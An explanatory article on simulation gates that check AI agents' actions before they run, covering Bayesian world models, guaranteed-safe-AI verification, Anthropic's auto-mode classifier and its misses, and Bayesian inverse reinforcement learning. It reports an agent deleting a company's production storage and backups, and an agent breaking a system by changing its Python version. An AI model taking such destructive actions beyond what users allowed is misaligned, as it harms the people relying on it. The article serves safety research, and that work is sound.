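# Learning human values with Bayesian world models and testing AI actions in simulation before they run: strengths and failure modes

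## What a simulation gate is and how its parts fit together

A simulation gate is a safety check for AI agents, which act on someone's behalf by running commands, editing files, sending messages and so on. Before a proposed action runs, the gate predicts its outcome, assesses whether that outcome would be acceptable to the people it affects, and allows or refuses the action. Researchers also call it a guardrail, a gatekeeper, a verifier or a shield.

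Simulation gates are meant to address a limit of ordinary testing. Before releasing a system, developers try it on a finite number of tasks and look for harmful results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, describes these tests as spot checks, which do not show how the system will behave in situations nobody tried. Checking each action in the situation where the agent proposes it would address this, but people cannot review every action by hand, so Bengio wants to automate the review.

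Suppose someone asks an office agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old logs. The agent is the *proposer*. A *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action in a given situation, predicts that the deletion would free up space, remove the folder, and perhaps leave a backup from which somebody could restore the files. The gate then uses an account of what people value to assess whether the loss would matter to anyone. The system may have learned this account, or people may have written it as a *safety specification*, a statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. Finally, a decision rule determines whether the command runs. In the simplest version, the gate adds up the predicted probability of harm and lets the command run if the total is below a threshold that people have chosen. Otherwise, it returns the command to the agent, which can propose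 something else.

### Hypotheses and their weights

The gate cannot be sure that a backup exists or that nobody needs the logs. A Bayesian gate therefore works with several hypotheses at once, where a hypothesis is one complete candidate account of how the world works, of what people value, or of both. Each hypothesis carries a probability. Its *prior* is the probability before the gate takes the evidence into account, and its *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule links the two:

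P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis and D is the evidence. P(h) is the prior, P(h | D) is the posterior, and P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing D if h were true. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose an office has 150 folders and 100 of them have a usable backup, so the prior probability that a folder has one is two thirds. The backup console shows a success mark for 76 of the 100 folders with a usable backup and, wrongly, for 4 of the 50 without. The log folder is one of the 80 folders with a success mark. Since 76 of those 80 have a usable backup, the posterior probability that the log folder has one is 76/80, or 0.95. Because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence.

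Suppose the gate also assigns a probability of 0.4 to people needing the logs, based on its information about the office, and treats this as independent of whether a backup exists. This gives four joint hypotheses, each weighted by the product of the probabilities of its two parts.

| Backup exists? | Logs needed? | Weight | Does deletion cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | No |
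| Yes | Yes | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | No |
| No | No | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | Yes |

Deleting the logs causes harm only if there is no backup and people need them, so the predicted probability of harm is 0.02. The gate allows the deletion if the threshold is 0.05 and refuses it if the threshold is 0.01.

Only the least probable hypothesis in the table predicts harm, so a gate that kept just the likeliest hypothesis, or even the three likeliest, would predict none. This problem is central to Bengio's case against ordinary training methods. A network trained to fit its data may come to rely on one of many theories that fit equally well, and it can then be confident and wrong. *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with a robot facing two doors and two equally probable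 theories. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it finds cake if it goes right. Under the second, there is cake on the left and nothing on the right. A robot that picks one theory at random and goes for the cake kills people with probability one quarter, because they die only if it picks the second theory and the first is true. A robot that considers both theories goes right, because neither theory predicts deaths there.

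The independence assumption may also be wrong. If the backup software skips files that are in use, the folders without a backup are the ones people are most likely to need. With the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.4, the probability of harm could then be as high as 0.05, two and a half times the figure in the table.

Agents usually take more than one step, and a sequence of decisions is usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a *reward function*, which scores how good each outcome is for the people concerned. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a safety cost beside the reward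 and drops the assumption that the agent sees the true state. The office agent, for example, sees a success mark on a console but not the backup itself. In the survey's sense, a world model turns the history of observations into a belief about the present state, then gives a probability distribution over the results of each action. According to the survey, two histories can look alike for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that matters for safety. For example, a model that has learned only to predict free disk space could do so perfectly without representing backups.

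A reward function lets an agent trade harms against benefits, but a safety specification does not. A reward function for the office might give a small positive score for freed space and a large negative score for lost records, so an agent could accept some lost records if that freed enough space. Under a safety specification, harm either happens or it does not, as in the table, and no amount of freed space makes up for it.

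### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general statement of the design. It is a position paper whose authors include Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. In a guaranteed safe AI system, as the paper defines it, three components together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

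In the formal version, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies when that number is in a permissible range. For the log folder, ψ could be the probability that no harm occurs, here 0.98, and the office might permit only values of 0.99 and above. The framework covers verification both ahead of time and while the system runs. A gate is the second kind and checks one action at a time.

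The definition uses a *set* of distributions to represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. For example, we might know only that the probability that people need the logs is between 0.2 and 0.6. The predicted probability of harm then ranges from 0.01 to 0.03, and a cautious verifier should approve the action only if 0.03 is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable. The verifier would check the specification against every pattern of behaviour in a broad class.

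Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that the agent never issues a delete command outside a certain directory. To check whether a deletion would hurt anybody, the verifier needs a model of the world that connects the command to its outcome.

The framework allows guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. Next is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which the true probability never exceeds. The weakest is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as computation grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Informal testing is at level 1, probabilistic inference that converges in the limit is at level 6, sound bounds are at level 9, and proofs short enough for a person to read and check are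 at level 10. They hold that strong guarantees require level 8 or higher. Bengio proposes training large neural networks to approximate the posterior, and he expects the approximation to approach the exact Bayesian answer as the networks grow and train for longer. On that argument alone, such a gate is nearer to level 6 than to level 9, because the approximation is expected to converge but nobody has shown how large its error may be today.

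All of these guarantees, including the proof, hold relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to discount for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in reality. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 0.90 over a hundred steps. The guarantees also depend on the specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A verifier does only the first, so it could certify a deletion as harmless if the specification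 doesn't mention logs.

Critics can object that the world is too complicated for any model to support such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both replies have merit, although the first works only for uncertainty that someone thought to include. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because a model buried inside a capable agent is of little use to a verifier that cannot read it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) addresses this difficulty, arguing that agents should build a symbolic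 abstraction that can be formally analyzed, alongside the predictive model they learn from experience.

### Judging the action or judging what follows

Most checks on agents don't simulate anything. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a predictive gate, calls a check *reactive* if it judges safety from the current state and the proposed action alone. Such a check can stop a click on a phishing link, but it has trouble with actions that look reasonable now and do damage later. In one of the paper's examples, cleaning logs can leave a future audit with nothing to trace. In another, an agent setting up a software project changes the computer's main Python version to get the code running. This looks like a routine upgrade, but it breaks the package managers and services that depend on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. The paper adds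 that a check that predicts the next state still needs a way to judge whether that state is safe.

Checks without a simulation step can still be useful, and one is widely used. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in which a language model classifies each risky action by the company's coding agent before it runs. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and is instructed to weigh a command's real-world effect, but Anthropic describes no separate step that simulates the consequences. On 10,000 real commands from employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but with so few cases the true rate could be much higher or lower. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode has since become the default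 in Claude Code and that in internal evaluations it caught more dangerous actions than developers did when clicking through permission prompts.

Simulation probably would not have caught most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In those cases, the classifier recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Predicting more of the action's consequences would not have corrected that mistake. The log folder poses a different problem for this design. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's commands from the classifier's input so that hostile text in them cannot influence its decision. If the office agent had looked up the backup status, the classifier's input would have included the lookup but not the result.

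An incident at a company called PocketOS in 2026 shows how much can depend on that answer. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that an AI agent, after running into a credential problem, took nine seconds to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The latest backups were on the same volume and were deleted too. A backup had existed until that moment, so the useful hypothesis for a gate is that a copy exists *and survives the action*. Testing it requires a model of what the action does. If the office backup were on the same disk as the logs and the deletion took both, the probability of harm would be 0.4 instead of 0.02. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) adds that Railway also kept disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting in touch. A world model that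 included only the customer's own backups would have wrongly predicted a permanent loss.

### What the design promises and what it requires

The main attraction of a simulation gate is that it can catch a harmful action before anyone is harmed. An agent that learns by trial and error has to delete something to find out that the deletion was a mistake, but a gate can simulate the deletion first. This matters most for harms that no one can undo.

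The design also makes uncertainty visible. An auditor who doubts the figure of 0.02 can trace it to a 0.05 and a 0.4 and dispute either one. Dalrymple and colleagues see a political benefit in this, since regulators and the public can challenge stated assumptions in a way they can't challenge the inside of a neural network.

People also don't have to write down everything they care about. The FAR.AI talk recommends keeping a probability distribution over the reward functions that fit the available evidence, because relying on a single estimate can lead an agent to seek out actions that the estimate rates too highly. The 0.4 in the example defines a very simple distribution of this kind. The office never wrote a rule about old logs, but the gate still gives weight to the possibility that somebody wants them.

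A simulation gate works only if its predictions are good, including those about rare and delayed effects, its account of values is good, and its decision rule uses both. If the account of values is poor, the gate will misjudge outcomes it predicted correctly. If the decision rule ignores the predictions, the agent may go ahead with an action that was correctly predicted to cause harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined prediction and its use separately in agents that run on language models, and found problems with both. Risk forecasts were markedly worse over longer horizons. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts, some of the safety gains remained, so the content of the forecasts cannot have produced those gains. After a sandbox, an isolated test environment, had confirmed the forecast for a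 particular action, agents still broke safety rules later in the same task.

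## Building the world model and running a proposed action through it

A gate needs a world model to predict what deleting the log folder would do. Whoever builds the model chooses what kind to use, how to represent uncertainty in it, and how many steps ahead to simulate.

### Hand-written models

A model that people write by hand is the easiest kind to inspect. For the log folder, it might record whether the folder exists, whether a usable backup exists, which disk holds the backup, and whether anyone needs the logs. One rule would be that a deleted folder no longer exists, and another that erasing a disk removes every backup on it. If the model is causal, it also records which variables influence which, so it can predict what an intervention would change. For example, a success mark on the backup console is evidence of a backup, but a causal model can predict that setting the mark by hand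 wouldn't create one.

Anyone who knows the office can read these rules and dispute them, and software can sometimes prove what they imply. But the model contains only what its builders thought to include. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every potential effect that bears on the safety specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate, or allow for more outcomes than can really occur. If a model doesn't record which disk holds the backup, it could treat any deletion as one that might destroy the backup. The gate would then raise more false alarms, but it wouldn't miss a harm for lack of that fact.

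The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build gates based on formal models in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA (2024) planned for advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that combined scientific world models with mathematical proofs and would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA divided the work into a platform for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help experts build the models, and applications.

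The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon supply many of the capabilities that the machine-learning teams were meant to develop. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the platform. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now describes the aim as an open-source toolkit with which AI agents write formal models and proofs for people to audit.

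The programme runs until the end of 2027. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed active and closed theory projects and open funding for cybersecurity. Some of this work could still be used in a gate. The thesis calls for a modeling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and for specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But a gatekeeper for AI agents is no longer the programme's main goal, and ARIA doesn't report a working one for general-purpose agents.

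Writing models by hand takes a lot of work. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann notes that proving things about a system has historically scaled poorly with the system's size, and she is counting on AI to change that.

### Learned models

Other world models learn from recorded interactions. A *latent dynamics model* compresses each observation into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one and the action. It can capture things that are hard to write down as rules, such as how a robot's legs respond to uneven ground. However, it needs many recordings, and its numbers have no labels that an auditor could read. The builder can train an extra output to answer a question from the safety specification, such as whether a usable backup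 exists, and test it on cases where the answer is known. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), recurrent models, which carry a running summary from step to step, gradually lose information from the distant past. Such a model could lose the information that somebody deleted a backup months ago.

A builder can also use a language model to predict an action's effects. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about computers and offices, so they can produce a prediction for almost any action. But as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, standard training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or long sequences of steps.

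Training a model on the environment it will simulate helps a lot. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, 99.9% of its next-state predictions were exactly right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model in general, scored 77% after seeing three examples. The fine-tuned model scored only 49% on StableToolBench, which covers calls to a wide range of software tools.

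The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is closer to what an office gate would need. The team trained language models to predict how systems respond, using more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including command lines, websites and Android phones. A judge model then compared their predictions with what the real systems had returned. The best version scored 58.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 58.3. No model scored above 38 on predicting the results of web searches. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities the judge rated.

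These scores don't measure whether such a model could protect the log folder. The model predicts the next *observation*, which on a command line is the text that appears on the screen. A successful delete command usually prints nothing, so the correct prediction is the same whether or not a backup exists. The gate would have to simulate something more revealing, such as an attempt to restore the files. The benchmark also requires only plausible predictions for file contents and other details that existed before the interaction began, since no simulator could determine them. That is a fair way to grade a simulator for training agents, but the existence of a backup is one of these details. The Qwen Team found that training agents in the simulator worked well only when the simulator received a sufficiently detailed initial state. A gate would therefore need to look up the backup status and give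 it to the model.

Some builders combine the approaches. *PatchWorld* (2026) uses executable programs as world models, which run without a language model. An auditor can read a program, unlike a network's weights, although a long machine-written program may still be hard to follow.

### Representing several hypotheses

The gate can calculate the posterior exactly because there are only four joint hypotheses about the log folder. Each further yes-or-no question doubles that number, and twenty questions give more than a million, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. It is also possible for some continuous quantities. For example, a *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole curves, and could represent uncertainty about how restore time depends on folder size. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) note in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent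 Decision Making* that Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets, depend heavily on a measure of similarity that is hard to choose, and rely on assumptions about noise that are often wrong.

A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of models trained separately, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If the models disagree, the gate treats the question as uncertain. Small ensembles are likely to miss improbable hypotheses. Even if each member were an independent draw from the true posterior, an ensemble of five would miss a hypothesis with a probability of 0.02 about 90% of the time, since 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. Reducing that figure to 5% would take about 150 members. Real members are not independent draws, and they may all make the same mistake if they learn from the same data.

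*Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws hypotheses from the posterior more directly. It makes small random changes to a hypothesis and accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits every hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. This can take a very long time, particularly when good hypotheses lie far apart with poor ones between them, so the method may be too slow for a gate that has to return an answer in seconds.

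*Variational inference* turns the problem into a search. The builder picks a family of simple distributions and finds the member q that is closest to the posterior p, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) × log( q(h) / p(h) )

In *amortised inference*, a neural network learns in advance to produce an approximate posterior for whatever evidence it receives. Most of the computation happens during training, so inference on each new case is quick. Bengio's proposal to train large networks to approximate the posterior is an example.

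An approximation can discard the hypothesis that predicts harm. Suppose again that the backup software skips files in use, and that people need every folder it has skipped. The true probabilities are then 0.60 for a backup of unneeded logs, 0.35 for a backup of needed logs, 0.05 for needed logs without a backup, and zero for unneeded logs without a backup. The simplest common family of approximations, called *mean-field*, treats whether there is a backup and whether the logs are needed as independent. If q gives any weight both to "no backup" and to "not needed", it also gives weight to the impossible combination, and the divergence becomes infinite. So q must drop one of the two. Dropping "no backup" gives a divergence of 0.05, against 0.92 for dropping "not needed". The best approximation in the family therefore predicts no harm, although the true probability of harm is 0.05. Richer families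 avoid this failure, but minimising the divergence in this direction still tends to leave out a small part of the posterior rather than spread the weight too widely.

### Is the Bayesian part worth having?

Some researchers doubt that this machinery adds much. They think the hard part of a proposal like Bengio's is finding out whether a hypothesis predicts harm. Averaging over a thousand models won't help if nobody can tell whether each one predicts harm, and if somebody can, an ordinary ensemble of such readable models would bring most of the benefit. They also point out that a posterior depends on its prior. With the prior implicit in ordinary neural networks, the posterior would contain many networks that had learned the same false pattern as a normally trained one. If someone had a better prior, developers could steer ordinary training towards it.

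Defenders reply that keeping several hypotheses helps most in new situations. An agent trained on video-game levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and may keep doing so when the coin is elsewhere. A learner that had kept both "get the coin" and "run right" as hypotheses would detect that the two now lead to different actions. Defenders concede that an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior would behave much like a very large ensemble. They expect an explicitly Bayesian method to need less computation or to make guarantees easier to prove, but this is speculative until someone produces a specific algorithm.

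A gate that has to account for a million hypotheses can still approve an action when the hypotheses agree on the point at issue. For example, hypotheses that differ on who reads the logs, and when, can still agree that deleting the logs is harmless if a copy survives.

The log folder example supports both the sceptics' claim that readable hypotheses are essential and the defenders' claim that one readable hypothesis isn't enough. The gate detects a risk only if it keeps the least probable hypothesis. This works only because the prior allowed for failed backups and because anyone can read from each hypothesis whether a backup exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether an approximate posterior does better than a large ensemble of equally readable models.

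### The rollout

Once the gate has a posterior, or an approximation to it, it can estimate the probability of harm as follows.

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Set up a starting state that fits both the hypothesis and what the gate has observed. Under "no backup", the simulated office has none.
3. Apply the proposed action and draw the next state from the hypothesis's predictions.
4. Choose what the agent and the people around it do next, using a model of their behaviour, and draw the state after that. Continue for H steps, where H is the *horizon*.
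5. Check every state against the safety specification. Record a 1 if harm occurred anywhere in the rollout and a 0 if not.
6. Repeat the whole procedure N times and average the results.

For the log folder, about 20 of 1,000 rollouts would end in harm, which gives an estimate of 0.02. The typical sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the probability of harm and N is the number of rollouts. Here it is about 0.004. With only 100 rollouts, the chance of seeing no harm at all would be 13%. Estimating the probability of rarer harms takes many more rollouts. One solution is to draw the worrying hypotheses more often and give them less weight. For example, the gate could draw "no backup" half the time instead of 5% of the time, and count each harm it finds there as 0.1.

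The gate must keep the same hypothesis for the whole rollout. Suppose the agent wants to delete ten folders whose backups all depend on one server, and the server has a 5% chance of having failed. The probability of losing all ten folders is then 5%. If the gate drew a new hypothesis at each step, it would treat the backup failures as independent and estimate that probability at about one in ten trillion.

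### How errors grow with the horizon

More rollouts reduce the sampling error, but they don't correct a wrong model. To see how much damage a wrong model can do, measure the error in each step by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

Suppose that for every state and action the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one. An argument called *coupling* then limits the error over H steps. Imagine the real world and the model running side by side from the same starting state. When two distributions are within ε of each other, it is always possible to draw one outcome from each in such a way that both outcomes have the right distribution and they differ with probability at most ε. As long as the two runs have matched, the agent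 has seen the same history in both and can take the same action, so the chance that the runs separate at the next step is at most ε. Over H steps, the chance that they separate at all is at most Hε. If they never separate, harm occurs in both runs or in neither. Therefore:

|true probability of harm − predicted probability of harm| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the prediction can be off by up to 0.05. If the predicted probability is 0.02, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.07, so the gate could not guarantee that the action meets a threshold of 0.05. That guarantee would require ε to be at most 0.0006. Errors about the starting state, such as a wrong probability that a backup exists, would add further error.

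*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one error by assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The coupling argument doesn't require that assumption, but it gives a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out.

The survey *World Models* describes faster growth, in which small errors multiply from step to step. This can happen when the error is a distance, such as the gap between a robot's simulated and real positions. If each step magnifies the existing error by 10% and adds 0.01, the error after 50 steps is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the error of a single step. An estimate of the probability of harm can't be off by more than 1, but a model whose predictions have drifted this far is useless for estimating it.

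The bound also requires ε to hold for *every* state and action that the rollouts might reach. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data, and a low average can hide very large errors. If one recorded step in a thousand is a deletion, a model that is completely wrong about deletions and perfect about everything else has an average error of 0.001. But the error is 1 whenever the gate uses the model to check a proposed deletion. Rare outcomes cause the same problem. If one deletion in a thousand causes a permanent loss, a model that always predicts a successful restore is right 99.9% of the time and misses every loss. Scores based on matching words can be even more misleading, since "the backup was deleted" and "the backup was not deleted" differ by one word.

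### Measurements of long rollouts

*MA-WAM* (2026) measures how predictions from learned dynamics models deteriorate over more steps, using teams of simulated agents. On a combat benchmark based on the game StarCraft, the median squared error rose from 0.057 after 8 steps to 0.187 after 16. On a simulated robotics benchmark, it rose from 0.199 to 0.268. The system therefore plans at most eight steps ahead and replans after every action.

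*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in small simulated worlds, built with exact rules so that a program could check each prediction. It scored the models by F1, which is 1 if a model predicts every change correctly and adds no false ones, and 0 if it gets none right.

| What the model received | F1 at the start | F1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
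| Brief descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Brief descriptions, true state after each step | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Explicit rules helped a great deal, which supports giving a language model a hand-written description of the backup system. Regular feedback kept the predictions nearly stable, but when the models had to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead in one go, they scored only about 0.15 on average. Half of the models were cheaper "Flash" versions and no Claude model was tested, so the best current systems may do better. Predicting what will happen also turned out to be a separate skill from predicting what would have happened under a different action. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.49 on the first and 0.32 on the second. A gate that compares an action with doing nothing needs both skills.

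Li and colleagues found less deterioration. They let agents carry out tasks inside the world model, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment directly. The ratio averaged between 0.91 and 0.96 in three text games with fixed rules, but only 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated online shop with varied search results. For one agent in WebShop, starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. An office probably has more in common with the shop than with the games. The ratio measures whether successful plans carry over to the real environment, so a model could score well and still predict harm poorly.

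These results are hard to compare with each other. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), most benchmarks test a single horizon and don't report how performance changes as the horizon grows. A builder would have to measure this for the office's own systems before choosing H.

Short rollouts with frequent replanning suit a planner that can correct its course. They help a gate less, because the gate has to evaluate an irreversible deletion before it happens, and the harm may come months later, when an auditor asks for the logs. Fewer, larger steps may work better, such as "the agent deletes the folder", "an auditor asks for the logs" and "someone tries to restore them". Three steps with an error of 0.005 each permit a total error of 0.015, while 50 steps with an error of 0.001 each permit 0.05. Researchers have also trained models to predict several future states at once. *World Models*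 reports that one such model performed 44% better than one-step models on a set of simulated movement tasks.

### Actions that are missing from the data

The results of Li and colleagues also show that a world model can be less reliable when an agent acts unlike the agents in the training data. They trained their main world models on the behaviour of a single agent, GPT-4o. The models worked well for other strong agents, but for the weaker GPT-4o mini the ratio was often below 0.7. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o mini's less purposeful actions, which took the simulation into situations that the training data didn't cover.

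More varied training data helped the world model with an agent that was not in the data. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the researchers compared a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o recordings with one trained on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81 with the varied data. The average for the four agents barely changed.

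The gate can cause the same problem by changing how the agent behaves. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, agents in WebShop simulated the final purchase and went ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but with up to fifty it was only 26%. They suggest that repeated checks push the agent into behaviour that the world model predicts less well. A proposer that searches for plans the gate will approve could make this worse.

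Dangerous actions are especially likely to be missing from the data because competent staff rarely take them. Years of office records may contain thousands of routine clean-ups but no deletion of the only copy of something important. To train the world model to predict the effects of such a deletion correctly, its builder will have to create examples, for instance by letting agents delete files in disposable copies of the office's systems and recording what can still be restored.

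## Learning what people value from what they do and say

The gate's probability of 0.4 that people need the old logs has so far been an assumption. A gate can learn this probability from what people do, the objectives they write down, and how they answer questions.

The usual method for learning from actions is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to derive a probability distribution over reward functions.

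### A model of how people choose

To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs a prior over reward functions and a likelihood model, which gives the probability of each choice under each reward function. People make mistakes, so the standard likelihood model doesn't assume that they always pick the best action. It assumes that they pick better actions more often:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

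The left-hand side is the probability that a person in state s takes action a if their reward function is r. Q(s, a) is the value of the action under r, meaning the total reward the person can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person. Researchers call this the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* model.

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the best action. Only differences in value matter, because adding the same amount to every Q leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a series of choices, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices, which assumes the choices are independent once the reward function is fixed.

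Suppose people need one in five folders like the log folder, so the prior probability that they need this one is 0.2. A worker then restores an old log from last year's archive. The archive is separate from the folder's backup, so the restore isn't evidence about whether that backup works. The gate's likelihood model gives the restore a probability of 0.8 if people need the logs and 0.3 if they don't, since people sometimes restore a file out of curiosity or by mistake.

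| Do people need the logs? | Prior | Probability of the restore | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| No | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The softmax formula produces both likelihoods. In this example, β = 1 and the worker has two options, restoring the log or leaving it. If people need the logs, restoring is worth 1.39 more than leaving. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, the probability of restoring is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If nobody needs the logs, restoring wastes time and is worth 0.85 less than leaving. Since exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, the probability is 0.43/(0.43 + 1) = 0.3.

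The posterior depends on β, which someone has to choose. With the same values, the posterior would be 0.60 if β = 2 and 0.30 if β = 0.5, and it would stay at 0.2 if β = 0. Across these choices, the predicted probability of harm from the deletion would range from 0.01 to 0.03. Behaviour alone isn't always enough to determine which β is right.

Inaction is also evidence. If the worker had opened the archive and left the log there, the posterior would have fallen to about 0.07. A restore by a second worker would raise the posterior from 0.4 to 0.64. But if the first worker tried again after a failed restore, the two attempts would not be independent, and the gate would count the same evidence twice.

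### Why the learner needs a world model

Ramachandran and Amir define the task as learning the reward function "given the dynamics of the system". An action's value depends on its consequences, so the learner can't infer anything about a person's values from a choice without knowing what the person could expect to get.

Suppose the archive software restores only whole months, and the worker wanted a spreadsheet stored beside the logs. The worker would then be equally likely to restore the month whether or not anyone needed the logs, so the posterior would stay at 0.2 even though the worker clicked the same button. A gate with a wrong model of the archive software would therefore also be wrong about what people value.

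When there is more than one plausible account of how the software works, a gate can update its hypotheses about the software and about people's needs together. Suppose each account of the software has a probability of 0.5, and the restore has a probability of 0.3 if the software restores whole months, whether or not people need the logs. The overall probability of the restore is then 0.55 if people need the logs and 0.3 if they don't, and the posterior probability that they need the logs is 0.31.

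### Larger problems

Computing Q takes the most computation because it requires solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's method samples reward functions by Markov chain Monte Carlo and must solve that problem repeatedly. Bayesian methods therefore remained limited to small problems, while methods that learn a single reward function were later applied to route-finding in Google Maps and to self-driving cars in heavy traffic.

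Researchers have also applied single-reward methods to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn one explicit reward from example responses, using a few features of each response. People can inspect such a reward, but it cannot represent a probability such as the 0.4.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of the planning by putting the probability distribution over the Q-values instead of the rewards. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one step:

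R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

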